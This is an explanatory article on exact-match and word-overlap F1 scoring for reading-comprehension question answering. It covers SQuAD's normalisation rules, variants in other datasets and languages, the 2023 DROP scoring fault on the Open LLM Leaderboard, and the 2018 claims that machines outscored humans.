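# Exact match and word-overlap F1 for scoring free-form answers in reading comprehension

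## How exact match and F1 score an answer

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. In the opening example of *SQuAD*, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), the passage is an encyclopedia paragraph on the weather and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer already marked as correct, here "gravity", is called the reference answer, and a question may have several. The answer a system returns is called the candidate answer. Some systems can only give extractive answers, which are continuous stretches of words (spans) copied from the passage. Others write free-form answers, which don't have to be copied from the passage, so they might return "gravity", "the force of gravity", or a whole paragraph that mentions gravity.

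Exact match (EM) and word-overlap F1 both score a system by comparing its candidate answer with a reference answer. EM gives 1 if the two strings are the same after light clean-up and 0 if they differ. F1, also called token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Both metrics are old and crude, but they are still widely used. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) looked at fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024 that involved training question-answering models and found that twelve used EM or F1.

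### Why compare strings at all

At first, people did the comparing. In 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems, ran a question-answering track with 198 questions. Twenty-five groups took part, and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged 37,927 responses. That is feasible once a year, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change made the system better. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, a 2000 paper by Breck, Burger and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, opens with this complaint and points out that marking answers by hand for a day takes that day away from improving the system.

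In 2000, Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice, who helped organise the TREC track, suggested a shortcut in which a program checks new responses against string patterns written for answers that assessors have accepted. But they warned that a program can hardly determine whether the difference between a new string and an already judged one matters to correctness (quoted in Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022, *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*).

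Counting shared words came out of the MITRE group at about the same time. In June 1999 Hirschman, Light and colleagues, in *Deep Read*, described a system that answered questions on children's reading exercises by picking a sentence from the story. They scored it on two quantities: recall, the share of the answer key's words that turn up in the response, and precision, the share of the response's words that turn up in the key. One question asked for the name of the national library. The key was "Library of Congress", which has two content words once "of" is gone. The sentence "But the Library of Congress was built for all the people" contains both, so recall is 100%, but it has seven content words in all, so precision is only 2/7, or 29%. (A footnote in the paper has the two denominators the wrong way round. The worked example has them right.)

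Later that year Breck, Burger and colleagues, in *A Sys Called Qanda*, tried the same idea on TREC responses and added the F measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This looks like the earliest use of token F1 in question answering, although they used it only to choose which of several phrasings in the answer key to compare a response with. They reported recall alone in their results, because the responses were all roughly the same length.

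Breck and colleagues went further in their 2000 paper, where a scoring program called Qaviar marked a response correct if its recall passed a threshold. They chose a yes-or-no score partly because they doubted that doubling the recall, say from 1/3 to 2/3, makes a response twice as good. Qaviar agreed with the human assessors 93% to 95% of the time, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy. The assessors had rejected 32,159 of the responses, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 85% of the time by those counts (the paper gives this baseline as 78%). The error rates are more informative. With the threshold at 25%, Qaviar passed 6.6% of the incorrect responses and failed 6.4% of the correct ones. That is still impressive for a program that only counts words, though the annotator who wrote the answer key had drawn on those same responses. Breck and colleagues also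 note that recall would not be enough once responses varied in length, and that precision would then be needed too.

### SQuAD and its definitions

The two scores took their present form with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It holds 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, almost a hundred times as many as earlier hand-labelled sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled the articles from the 10,000 that ranked highest on a measure of importance and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the shortest segment that answered each one. The researchers urged them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. For the development and test questions, other workers read the paragraph and the question and marked the shortest span that answered it, so each of these questions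 has at least three reference answers.

Earlier datasets often used multiple choice, which is easy to mark but gives the system a short list of options. When the answer is a span, the system must choose among all the stretches of text in the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues name as an important benefit that span answers are "easier to evaluate than free-form answers". The crowdworker and the system both copy from the same paragraph, so when they find the same answer, they can differ only in where it starts and stops. Most of the answers are also short: dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of them, names 32.6% and common noun phrases 31.8%. A system that writes its own answers may use words that aren't in the passage, and its answers may be longer.

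EM, on SQuAD, is the percentage of questions for which the candidate exactly matches any one of the references. Before comparing, the scoring program puts both strings into lower case, strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and tidies the spaces, a clean-up known as normalisation. For F1 it then splits each string at the spaces. Each piece is a token, which in English mostly means a word. The definitions are:

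precision = shared tokens / candidate tokens

recall = shared tokens / reference tokens

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If no token is shared, F1 is 0 by decree, since the formula would divide zero by zero. Substituting the first two lines into the third makes most of it cancel, and leaves the short form that appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (candidate tokens + reference tokens)

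F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which keeps a system from scoring well by doing well on only one of them. Another question on the weather passage asks where droplets collide with ice crystals. The reference answer is "within a cloud", which has two tokens after the article is removed. If a system copies the whole sentence containing those words, which has 17 tokens counted the same way, its recall is perfect and its precision is 2/17, or about 0.12. An ordinary average of the two would be about 0.56, even though the system did not pick out the answer. F1 is 4/19, or about 0.21.

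When a token repeats, the official SQuAD program counts how many times it occurs in the candidate and in the reference, and uses the smaller number as the count of shared tokens. The internet company Naver reproduces the program in its software documentation. If the reference is "New York" and the candidate is "New York, New York", two of the candidate's four tokens are shared, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the program compared sets of distinct words instead, the repetition would not lower F1.

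### One answer, then four

Bulian and colleagues give an example from SQuAD. The passage describes the climate of Southern California, "with infrequent rain and many sunny days", and the question is what is typical of the weather there apart from the sun. The reference answer is "infrequent rain" and the candidate answer is "rain".

1. Normalisation changes nothing, since there are no capitals, articles or punctuation marks.
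2. The candidate has one token, the reference has two, and they share one.
3. Precision is 1/1 = 1. Every word in the candidate is in the reference.
4. Recall is 1/2 = 0.5. Half of the reference is missing.
5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and the short form agrees: 2 × 1 / (1 + 2).
6. EM is 0, because the strings differ.

"Rain" is a bad answer because it leaves out the word that mattered. In an example from a Stanford course handout, the reference is "Albert Einstein" and the system answers "Einstein". The counts are the same as for "rain", so EM is again 0 and F1 is again 0.67, but most people would accept this answer.

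When a question has several references, the program scores the candidate against each one separately and keeps the highest score. For example, two of SQuAD's crowdworkers answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose both are references and a system answers "movement of the trough". It shares one token with the shorter reference, for an F1 of 2/5, or 0.4, and three tokens with the longer one, for an F1 of 6/7, or 0.86. The program keeps the 0.86. An extra reference can raise a score but never lower it, so the same system may look better on a dataset simply because its makers collected more answers per question.

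Averaging comes last. As *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) sets out, the maximum comes first, question by question, and the mean over all questions follows. Here are four questions, three on the precipitation passage and one on California, with invented candidates apart from the last:

| Question | Reference | Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
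| What makes precipitation fall? | gravity | gravity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which other form does it take? | graupel | showers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Where do droplets hit ice crystals? | within a cloud | in a cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What else is typical of the weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | 0.625 | 0.5 | **54.2%** | **25%** |

The system scores 25% on EM and 54.2% on F1 for the same four answers. The last two rows account for the entire 29.2-point gap, because a perfect match earns full marks on both scores and a complete miss earns nothing on either. The correct answer "In a cloud" contributes 12.5 points to the gap, and the wrong answer "Rain" contributes 16.7. A wide gap between EM and F1 therefore means that many candidates overlap with their references without matching them, but it doesn't show whether those candidates are correct.

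Every question has the same weight in this average, regardless of answer length. A reader cannot calculate the average F1 from the average precision and recall. The harmonic mean of 0.625 and 0.5 is 55.6%, while the average F1 is 54.2%. Skipping hard questions does not raise a system's score, because the SQuAD program gives each unanswered question 0 and still counts it in the average.

F1 is almost never lower than EM. The exception occurs in the original program when normalisation leaves both answers empty. If the correct answer is "A", as in the vitamin, and the system also answers "A", normalisation deletes both as articles. The two empty strings are identical, so EM is 1, but they share no tokens, so F1 is 0. SQuAD 2.0, a later version, added over 50,000 unanswerable questions. A system declines to answer by returning an empty string, so the program for that version had to handle empty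 answers properly. In the code that Naver reproduces, F1 is 1 if both answers are empty and 0 if only one is.

QuAC, a set of questions asked during a conversation, lets annotators mark a question as unanswerable. *BOS Summary* (2026) scores QuAC with the SQuAD formulas but counts a question as unanswerable when at least half of its references say so, and the system must then abstain to get any credit. If fewer than half say so, those references are removed before scoring.

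### What has no effect on F1

F1 depends only on the counts of words in the two strings, so it ignores word order. Breck and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same words. Scoring one against the other gives an F1 of 1 but an EM of 0.

Neither F1 nor EM takes the question into account. If asked which types of teachers are retiring the most, a system that answers "secondary school" has said as much as the reference, "secondary school teachers", because the question supplies the missing noun. Bulian and colleagues give this pair an F1 of 0.8, and it would score the same under a question that "secondary school" didn't answer. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs that both score 0.5. "Joseph Biden" is a fine answer to who was the US president in 2023, where the reference is "Joe Biden", but "2021" is, by their rules, an incorrect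 answer to when Biden took office, where the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". They list the second pair's precision as 0.33 and its recall as 1, the reverse of the usual definitions, but F1 is unaffected because it stays the same when the candidate and reference are swapped. This symmetry is also a weakness, because leaving out a necessary detail can lower the score as much as adding a harmless one.

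The passage matters less often, but it can determine whether two answers agree. In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla predicts that "Queen Bees" will run the future, by which he means women. Only someone who has read the passage would accept "women" in place of "Queen Bees", and the F1 between the two answers is 0 because they share no words.

### Other scores with the same name

Token F1 uses the same formula as the F1 score for classifiers but counts different things. For a spam filter, precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, recall is the share of spam that the filter flagged, and the whole test set yields one F1 for the spam class. Token F1 counts words within a single answer, so each question gets its own score. Both kinds of F1 can appear in the same paper. Li and colleagues, for example, test token F1 as a way of marking answers, then use a classifier's F1 to report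 how well each marking method agrees with human judges. The word "macro" can apply to either kind, but for SQuAD it means an average over questions, while for a classifier it normally means an average over classes, such as correct and incorrect.

Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real search queries with Wikipedia pages, uses another kind of F1, which scores whole spans. Five annotators look at each test question, and if at least two of them find an answer, the system has to return an answer that one of the five marked. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it got right. If the annotators all marked "to the lungs" and the system returns "lungs", token F1 would be 0.67, but this F1 counts the answer as wrong because the span is different. Researchers also use an open version of the dataset, NQ-Open, usually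 scored with EM and token F1, so a reported F1 on "Natural Questions" could be either kind.

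## Removing articles, punctuation and case before comparison

Neither EM nor F1 compares answers as people wrote them. A program normalises both strings first, which is why "within a cloud" had only two tokens in the last section. The rules are short enough to read in full in the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, where a single line of code applies four functions, one inside the other, so that the innermost runs first. Here is what they do to an invented answer, "The U.S. Army's 1,000-man force":

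1. Convert everything to lower case: "the u.s. army's 1,000-man force".
2. Delete punctuation: "the us armys 1000man force".
3. Replace "a", "an" and "the" with a space, which here leaves some blank space at the front.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to one and trim the ends: "us armys 1000man force".

The result isn't English, but that does no harm because the reference goes through the same four steps and nobody has to read either string. If the original strings differ, however, these steps can leave answers with the same meaning different or make answers with different meanings identical.

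### What each step forgives and what it breaks

Converting answers to lower case lets "Gravity" match "gravity". By itself, this step rarely causes a wrong answer to be marked correct, since few wrong answers differ from right ones only in capitalization, as with "polish" and "Polish". It does the most harm later, when the program removes articles.

Deleting punctuation lets an answer match the reference even if they differ in a final full stop, quotation marks around a title, the comma in "1,000" or the full stops in "U.S." But the program also deletes marks that carry meaning. "$1.5 million" and "$15 million" both become "15 million", so EM is 1 for an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. The program also deletes minus signs, so "-5" is an exact match for "5", and currency and percent signs, so "$50" is an exact match for "50%". The programming languages C, C++ and C# all become "c".

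The program deletes punctuation without inserting a space, so the words on either side of a hyphen fuse. "s-block", the name of a region of the periodic table, becomes the single token "sblock", while "s block" remains two tokens. The two versions share no tokens, so an answer of "s block" gets 0 on both scores if the reference answer is "s-block". Similarly, "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which does not match "napoleon". F1 gives partial credit only for whole tokens that match, so a token that differs by one letter is scored the same as a completely different word.

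Normalization also leaves some punctuation in place, because it deletes only the 32 punctuation marks in ASCII, the basic character set that covers an American keyboard. If the passage prints "1914–1918" with an en dash and a system writes "1914-1918" with a hyphen, the first string is unchanged and the second becomes "19141918", for an F1 of 0. Curly apostrophes cause the same problem. The dollar sign in "$5" is removed, but the pound sign in "£5" is not. Accents also stay, so "Beyoncé" and "Beyonce" don't match.

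Removing articles lets two spans match when they differ only in whether they begin with an article, such as "the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". But the program has already converted the text to lower case, so it also removes the letter "A" when it is part of a name. "Tip A" becomes "tip", so the answer "tip" counts as an exact match. Similarly, "hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis" and "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin".

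Changing the order of the steps would only replace some errors with others. If the program removed articles before changing the case, it would keep the "A" in "Tip A", because the pattern matches only lower-case letters, but it would also keep "The" at the start of an answer. If it removed articles before punctuation, "state-of-the-art" would become "stateof art" instead of "stateoftheart".

The last step keeps double spaces, tabs and line breaks from affecting the comparison, and has no obvious drawback. The program for another dataset, DROP, also cleans up spaces, but only after checking for numbers, and that order later caused serious problems.

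These rules suit SQuAD, the task they came from, because its reference and candidate answers come from the same paragraph. A hyphen in "s-block" appears in both strings, so both become "sblock". Most of the mismatches above can arise only when an answer is written afresh. Systems that produce free-form answers do this, and their hyphens, dashes and apostrophes may differ from the passage's. False matches are also less of a worry on SQuAD, since a system can return "$15 million" in place of "$1.5 million" only if the passage contains both.

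### Answers that normalise to nothing

The program removes some answers entirely. It removes the grade "A" as an article, and does the same to "A+" after stripping the plus sign. It also removes both words of the band name "The The".

Version 1.1 of the SQuAD program does not handle this case, so a correct "A" gets an EM of 1 and an F1 of 0, as in the last section's vitamin example. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* gives two empty strings an F1 of 1. It also drops any reference that normalises to nothing. If none remain, it uses an empty string, which is also how it represents a question with no answer.

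The table shows how both programs handle a question whose correct answer is the grade "A", first with "A" as the only reference answer and then with "grade A" added as a second.

| References | Candidate | EM, v1.1 | F1, v1.1 | EM, v2.0 | F1, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | (empty) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A; grade A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A; grade A | grade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

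With one reference, version 2.0 gives full marks to the correct answer, but also to an empty one. The result in the fourth row is worse, because the program discards the reference "A" and keeps "grade A", which it has shortened to "grade". A system that answers "A" therefore scores 0, even though an annotator gave that answer. This is also an exception to the rule that an extra reference can't lower a score, since adding "grade A" takes the candidate "A" from 1 to 0. Such questions are presumably rare in SQuAD, but a test built around grades, blood groups or multiple-choice letters could contain many of them.

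The same procedure scores questions that really are unanswerable. An empty string gets 1 on both EM and F1, and any answer with text left after normalisation gets 0 on both, so the two scores are always equal and there is no partial credit. An answer such as "..." counts as declining to answer because normalisation removes all of it.

A system has to decline a question explicitly. If it leaves a question out of its file, version 1.1 scores that question 0. Version 2.0 prints a warning and excludes the question from the overall average, then stops with an error when it later tries to read the missing score.

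A system that declines every question by returning an empty string scores 50% on both EM and F1 if half of the test questions are unanswerable. To expose this, the program also prints separate averages for answerable and unanswerable questions, which for this system would be 0% and 100%.

Some systems answer every question and also estimate the probability that it has no answer. The version 2.0 program can read those estimates from a second file. When an estimate exceeds a threshold, the program treats the system as having declined to answer, and awards 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it isn't. If the correct answer is the grade "A", the program still lists the question as answerable, so a system that declines through its estimate gets 0, while one that declines with an empty string gets 1. The default threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the estimates have no effect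 unless the user lowers it.

The program can also search for the best threshold. It starts with the score for declining to answer every question, then goes through the questions from the one the system rated most answerable to the one it rated least. For an answerable question, it adds the score of the system's answer. For an unanswerable question that the system answered, it subtracts 1. The highest running total determines the threshold. The figures labelled "best" in the output come from this search, and they overstate the system's performance because the search uses the correct answers from the same test being scored.

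### How other datasets changed the rules

Many later datasets reused SQuAD's evaluation script. Some kept its normalisation unchanged, as in the *Official evaluation script for ReCoRD v1.0*, which scores answers to questions about news articles. Others changed the rules to suit their own answers.

The scoring program for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with documents to search for the answers, replaces each punctuation mark with a space instead of deleting it. It does the same to underscores and curly single quotation marks, as shown in TensorFlow's lightly modified copy, *Official evaluation script for v1.0 of the TriviaQA dataset* (2024). "S-block" and "s block" therefore become identical, and "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleon s", which gets an F1 of 0.67 against "Napoleon" where SQuAD's program gives 0. But "1,000" splits into "1" and "000" and no longer matches "1000", and "U.S." no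 longer matches "US". TriviaQA makes up for some of this by comparing each candidate with a list of alternative names for the answer.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can count, sort and do arithmetic with the contents of a paragraph. It has 96,567 questions, and 66.1% of the answers in its training set are numbers. SQuAD's F1 is a poor fit for such answers. If the reference is "43-yard field goal" and a system returns "39-yard field goal", two of the three tokens match and the answer scores 0.67, although the number is the part that matters. *DROP* therefore sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the two answers disagree.

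DROP's program also prepares the strings differently. It first splits them at spaces and hyphens. It then keeps the decimal point in any piece it can read as a number, and writes all numbers in one format, so that "10" becomes "10.0". As a result, "1.5 million" doesn't match "15 million". However, "$1.5 million" still matches "$15 million", because the program can't read a piece that starts with a dollar sign as a number, so it strips the punctuation from that piece, including the decimal point.

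Some DROP questions have several answers at once, such as the names of three villages. For these, AllenNLP's implementation of the metric, documented in *drop_em_and_f1*, accepts a list of strings. It pairs each string with the reference it overlaps most, using each reference once, and averages the F1 of the pairs. A system that correctly names two of the three villages gets 0.67.

HotpotQA asks questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, including some yes-or-no questions. Its evaluation program, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, uses SQuAD's normalisation and adds a rule that F1 is 0 if either normalised string is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two strings differ. Without this rule, a system that answered "no" would get 0.4 against the reference "no more than five". But the rule also penalises systems that answer in sentences. If the reference is "yes", the answer "Yes, both are American"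 scores 0.

The next table gives the F1 of five invented pairs under the four programs. The candidate is correct in the first two rows, wrong in the next two, and correct but wordy in the last.

| Reference | Candidate | SQuAD | TriviaQA | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-block | s block | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 million | 15 million | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
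| 43-yard field goal | 39-yard field goal | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 |
| no | No, they were not | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

"s block" gets either no credit or full credit depending only on which program scores it. TriviaQA's rules correct the first row but introduce an error in the second. DROP's rules do best on these five pairs, as expected, because three of them depend on a number.

People don't always score a dataset with its own program. In *eval utils*, code for a question-answering system, a programmer's note describes the use of SQuAD's program on HotpotQA as temporary and adds that HotpotQA has a different official one. PyTerrier, a toolkit for search engine experiments, takes its F1 function from HotpotQA, so its users get the yes-or-no rule whether or not their dataset was designed for it. If a paper reports "F1" without naming the program, readers have to guess which one was used.

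### Languages other than English

SQuAD's normalisation is specific to English in that it removes English articles and relies on spaces to separate words. MLQA, a dataset in the same format, covers English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Simplified Chinese, so both rules needed revisiting. Facebook's *Official evaluation script for the MLQA dataset* (2019) takes the answer language as an input and applies rules for that language. It also deletes every character that Unicode classes as punctuation, along with the ASCII marks. Deleting Unicode punctuation removes the en dash, so "1914–1918" now matches "1914-1918".

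The program has a separate list of articles for each language that needs one. The German list has twelve forms, from "ein" to "des". The Spanish list includes "el", "la", "los" and "las", which also begin many place names. Removing them turns "La Paz" into "paz", the Spanish word for peace, and "El Salvador" into "salvador". Vietnamese has no articles in the European sense, and the program instead removes five common function words, including those for "of" and "is". It removes no words for Hindi or Chinese.

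In Arabic the article is a prefix, the two letters "ال" at the front of a noun. The program's pattern matches those letters anywhere in a word, so it splits "إيطاليا" (Italy) into two tokens. This does not harm EM when both strings contain the word, but it changes the token counts used to compute F1.

Chinese is the bigger problem because it doesn't put spaces between words. Under SQuAD's rules, a whole Chinese answer would be a single token, so F1 would usually be the same as EM. The MLQA program instead treats each Chinese character as a token. If the reference is "北京市" (Beijing City) and the candidate is "北京" (Beijing), two characters match and F1 is 0.8 instead of 0. But this method also gives wrong answers credit for characters that match by coincidence. "南京" (Nanjing) is a different city, but it gets 0.5 against the reference "北京" because they share one of their two characters.

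As a result, F1 measures different things in different languages. Facebook lists an F1 of 57.5 in Chinese and 57.1 in Vietnamese for Multilingual-BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. The Chinese score is based on single characters, while the Vietnamese score is based on the pieces between spaces, which are mostly syllables. Because the units differ, the similar scores aren't good evidence that the model reads both languages equally well.

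Some current software still applies the English rules to every language. The documentation of micm_nlp, a 2026 library for testing language models, warns that its F1 removes only English articles, so scores in other languages are comparable with one another but not with published English results. Even comparisons among those other languages seem doubtful, because a Spanish answer gains or loses a token depending on whether it includes "la", while Hindi has no articles.

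Another multilingual dataset, MKQA, avoids part of the difficulty. Its program, *mkqa eval*, keeps yes-or-no answers in a separate field from the answer text and uses an empty string to mean there is no answer.

### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In November 2023, scoring rules that had been public for four years failed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely read public ranking of language models that anyone can download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the leaderboard. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced that it had added three tests that month, including DROP, and had run more than 2,000 models on them. The scores came from the Evaluation Harness, a program for running standard tests that the research group EleutherAI maintains.

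The DROP results looked wrong. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post reports that the overwhelming majority of models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. The team had expected DROP scores to rise with a model's average on the leaderboard's four original tests, but only a few models fit that pattern.

DROP's normalisation can cause a correct numerical answer to score 0 when a line break and more text follow it. Models on one leaderboard saw a few worked examples before each question, and many continued in the same format after answering. One output consisted of the correct answer, "10", then two line breaks, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". DROP's program splits a string at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage:" as one piece. Because that piece isn't a number, the program didn't rewrite it as "10.0". A later step separated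 the two words but left "10" unchanged. The program had rewritten the reference as "10.0", so the output had no words in common with it and F1 was 0.

A second fault was that the harness ended each model's output at the first full stop. A model about to answer "12.25" was cut off at "12", so no model got credit for an answer with a decimal point. A model that gave a whole number and then began inventing another passage continued until that passage's first full stop, and the extra words lowered its precision. Hugging Face, working with the team behind Zeno, a tool for inspecting model outputs, examined five models and found that good models that wrote long outputs had lower F1 scores as a result.

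In the census example, F1 is 0 with both faults. If the number rule had worked, one of the eight tokens in the output would have matched, and F1 would have been 2/9, or 0.22. If the output had ended at the line break, F1 would have been 1. So models lost points in the ranking mainly for text after the answer, which has little to do with reading a paragraph or doing arithmetic.

Hugging Face tried to repair the scores without rerunning the models, by cutting each output at its first line break and scoring it again. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on the other tests. This agreement is weak evidence on its own, since a new test should measure something the old ones don't, but the outputs leave little doubt about the faults.

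The repair could not restore the digits that the harness had cut off. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the output began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that might have been incomplete. The team concluded that more than half of the examples would need a fresh run. That would take a lot of computing, since the whole update had taken eight years of GPU time (the original announcement said one year). They instead removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone produced a new version of the scoring.

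According to Hugging Face, the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly. Dua and colleagues had limited answers to spans, numbers and dates so that scoring would be "easy and accurate", and the systems they tested in 2019 returned short answers with nothing after them. The rules had probably never been applied to an answer followed by a line break and a made-up passage. A leaderboard user, binhtang, had spotted the problem. In the discussion under the announcement, binhtang pointed to the line in the harness that set the full stop as the end of an answer, and suggested cutting the outputs at the word "Passage:" before scoring.

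### Differences between programs in 2026

DROP is in use again, but there is no agreed way to score it, and testing software still varies in how it runs the test. Inspect Evals' *DROP*, from a collection of tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create, reports simple accuracy and puts three worked examples in the prompt by default. DeepEval's *DROP* uses exact matching and five worked examples. Dua and colleagues reported EM and their own version of F1. A gap of a few points between two models' DROP scores may therefore come from the software.

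EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness now mostly lets whoever sets up a test decide which clean-up rules to apply. According to its *Metrics* page, the exact-match function accepts the rules as options. The page also lists an "F1", but this is the classifier's F1 from the previous section. It compares predicted labels with correct ones on multiple-choice tests, so it is the wrong metric for scoring written answers.

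Some programs make lowercasing optional. Hugging Face's general-purpose *Exact Match metric* can ignore case, punctuation or numbers, but it is case-sensitive by default, so "Gravity" scores 0 against "gravity". micm_nlp normalises in the same way as SQuAD but counts each distinct word once, so the repeated "New York" of the previous section would get full marks.

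## When partial credit is the better measure

Two people who agree on the answer to a SQuAD question often highlight different words in the passage. Their answers differ most often in where they start and stop. Normalisation can remove an article or a comma, but it can't fix this. These differences are the main argument for F1's partial credit, and several groups have collected data on how much they matter.

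### How people score

To measure human performance on SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second crowdworker's answer to each question as the candidate and kept the other workers' answers as references. On the test set, people scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to non-essential phrases that one person included and another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0.67 on F1 but 0 on EM.

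The problem is worse for clauses and verb phrases than for names and dates. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4% for people's names and 93.9% for dates, but 84.5% for clauses and 82.4% for verb phrases. It's usually obvious where a name ends, but less obvious how much of a sentence to copy when the answer is something somebody did.

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, saw a larger effect with questions about CNN articles, where 18.3% of the answers are clauses, against 3.7% on SQuAD. Four English speakers answered 1,000 of these questions and scored 46.5% on EM and 69.4% on F1. The same four people also answered 1,000 SQuAD questions, with scores of 65.0% and 80.7%. Moving from SQuAD to news articles therefore cost them 18.5 points of EM but only 11.3 points of F1. Some of that drop is probably real, since the news questions need more inference, but it's hard to believe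 that four fluent readers misunderstood more than half of what they were asked. Trischler and colleagues blame the low scores on equally good ways of marking an answer, such as "1996" and "in 1996". (They give the F1 of this pair as 0.5, but the usual formula gives 0.67.)

### The January 2018 claims

The choice between EM and F1 became news in January 2018, when systems from Microsoft and Alibaba each outscored people on SQuAD. Alibaba's news site announced the result under the headline *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a story from Bloomberg, gives the scores as 82.44 for Alibaba's system and 82.304 for people.

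Those are EM scores. Stanford's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1 also lists F1, and there both systems were well behind. (The human scores on the leaderboard are higher than the ones above, which come from version 1.0 of the dataset.)

| | EM | F1 | Average F1 of answers that weren't exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.304 | 91.221 | 0.50 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ (3 January) | 82.650 | 88.493 | 0.34 |
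| Alibaba, SLQA+ (5 January) | 82.440 | 88.607 | 0.35 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because only answers that don't exactly match a reference add to the gap between F1 and EM. For people, the gap is 8.917 points and 17.696% of answers don't match, so those answers have an average F1 of 0.50.

People and machines missed the reference about equally often, but people's misses were much closer to it. We would expect this if people mostly disagreed about where to stop and the systems more often picked the wrong part of the passage. EM can't measure this difference. Overlap doesn't prove that an answer is right, so the F1 column isn't conclusive, but here F1 was the better guide to whether machines had caught up. The first leaderboard entry to beat people on F1 was Microsoft's nlnet, which scored 91.677 on 26 September 2018, almost nine months later.

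The human score was also easy to beat. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended that their workers answer five questions every two minutes, at $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, quotes Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. In one of the article's examples, a worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building". The question was vague, which lowered the human score. F1 gives no partial credit here because the two answers share no words.

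*Know What You Don't Know* (2018) reports that the SQuAD 2.0 researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. They acknowledge that the older figure, based on one person's answer, probably underestimates human accuracy. The new human scores were 86.831 on EM and 89.452 on F1, a gap of 2.6 points instead of 8.9. Voting presumably helped narrow the gap by removing unusual spans, but part of the narrowing comes from the unanswerable questions, on which EM and F1 are always equal. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) still gives the older scores, 82.304 on EM and 91.221 on F1, as the known level of human performance.

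### Which near misses people accept

None of this shows directly how often an answer that misses the reference is correct. To find out, Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, the passage, the reference answer and a system's candidate, and asked up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would the person asking learn at least as much from it as from the reference, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or needless added?
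3. Does it drop important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

The rating ended once the rater answered "yes" to either of the first two questions. A candidate counted as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the last two questions only record what was wrong with a rejected answer. Unlike F1, this definition of equivalence isn't symmetric, because an equivalent candidate can add useful information to the reference but can't leave any out.

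The raters gave 23,260 ratings to 17,655 different combinations of question, passage, reference and candidate. About half of the combinations came from SQuAD's training questions. Bulian and colleagues split these questions into five parts and trained five copies of a language model, each on four of the parts, then used each copy to generate candidates for the part it hadn't seen. The other half came from the development set, with candidates from BiDAF (2016) and the much stronger XLNet (2019) and Luke (2020). Before the rating, the researchers removed every candidate that matched a reference exactly, so the ratings cover only answers that EM marks as wrong.

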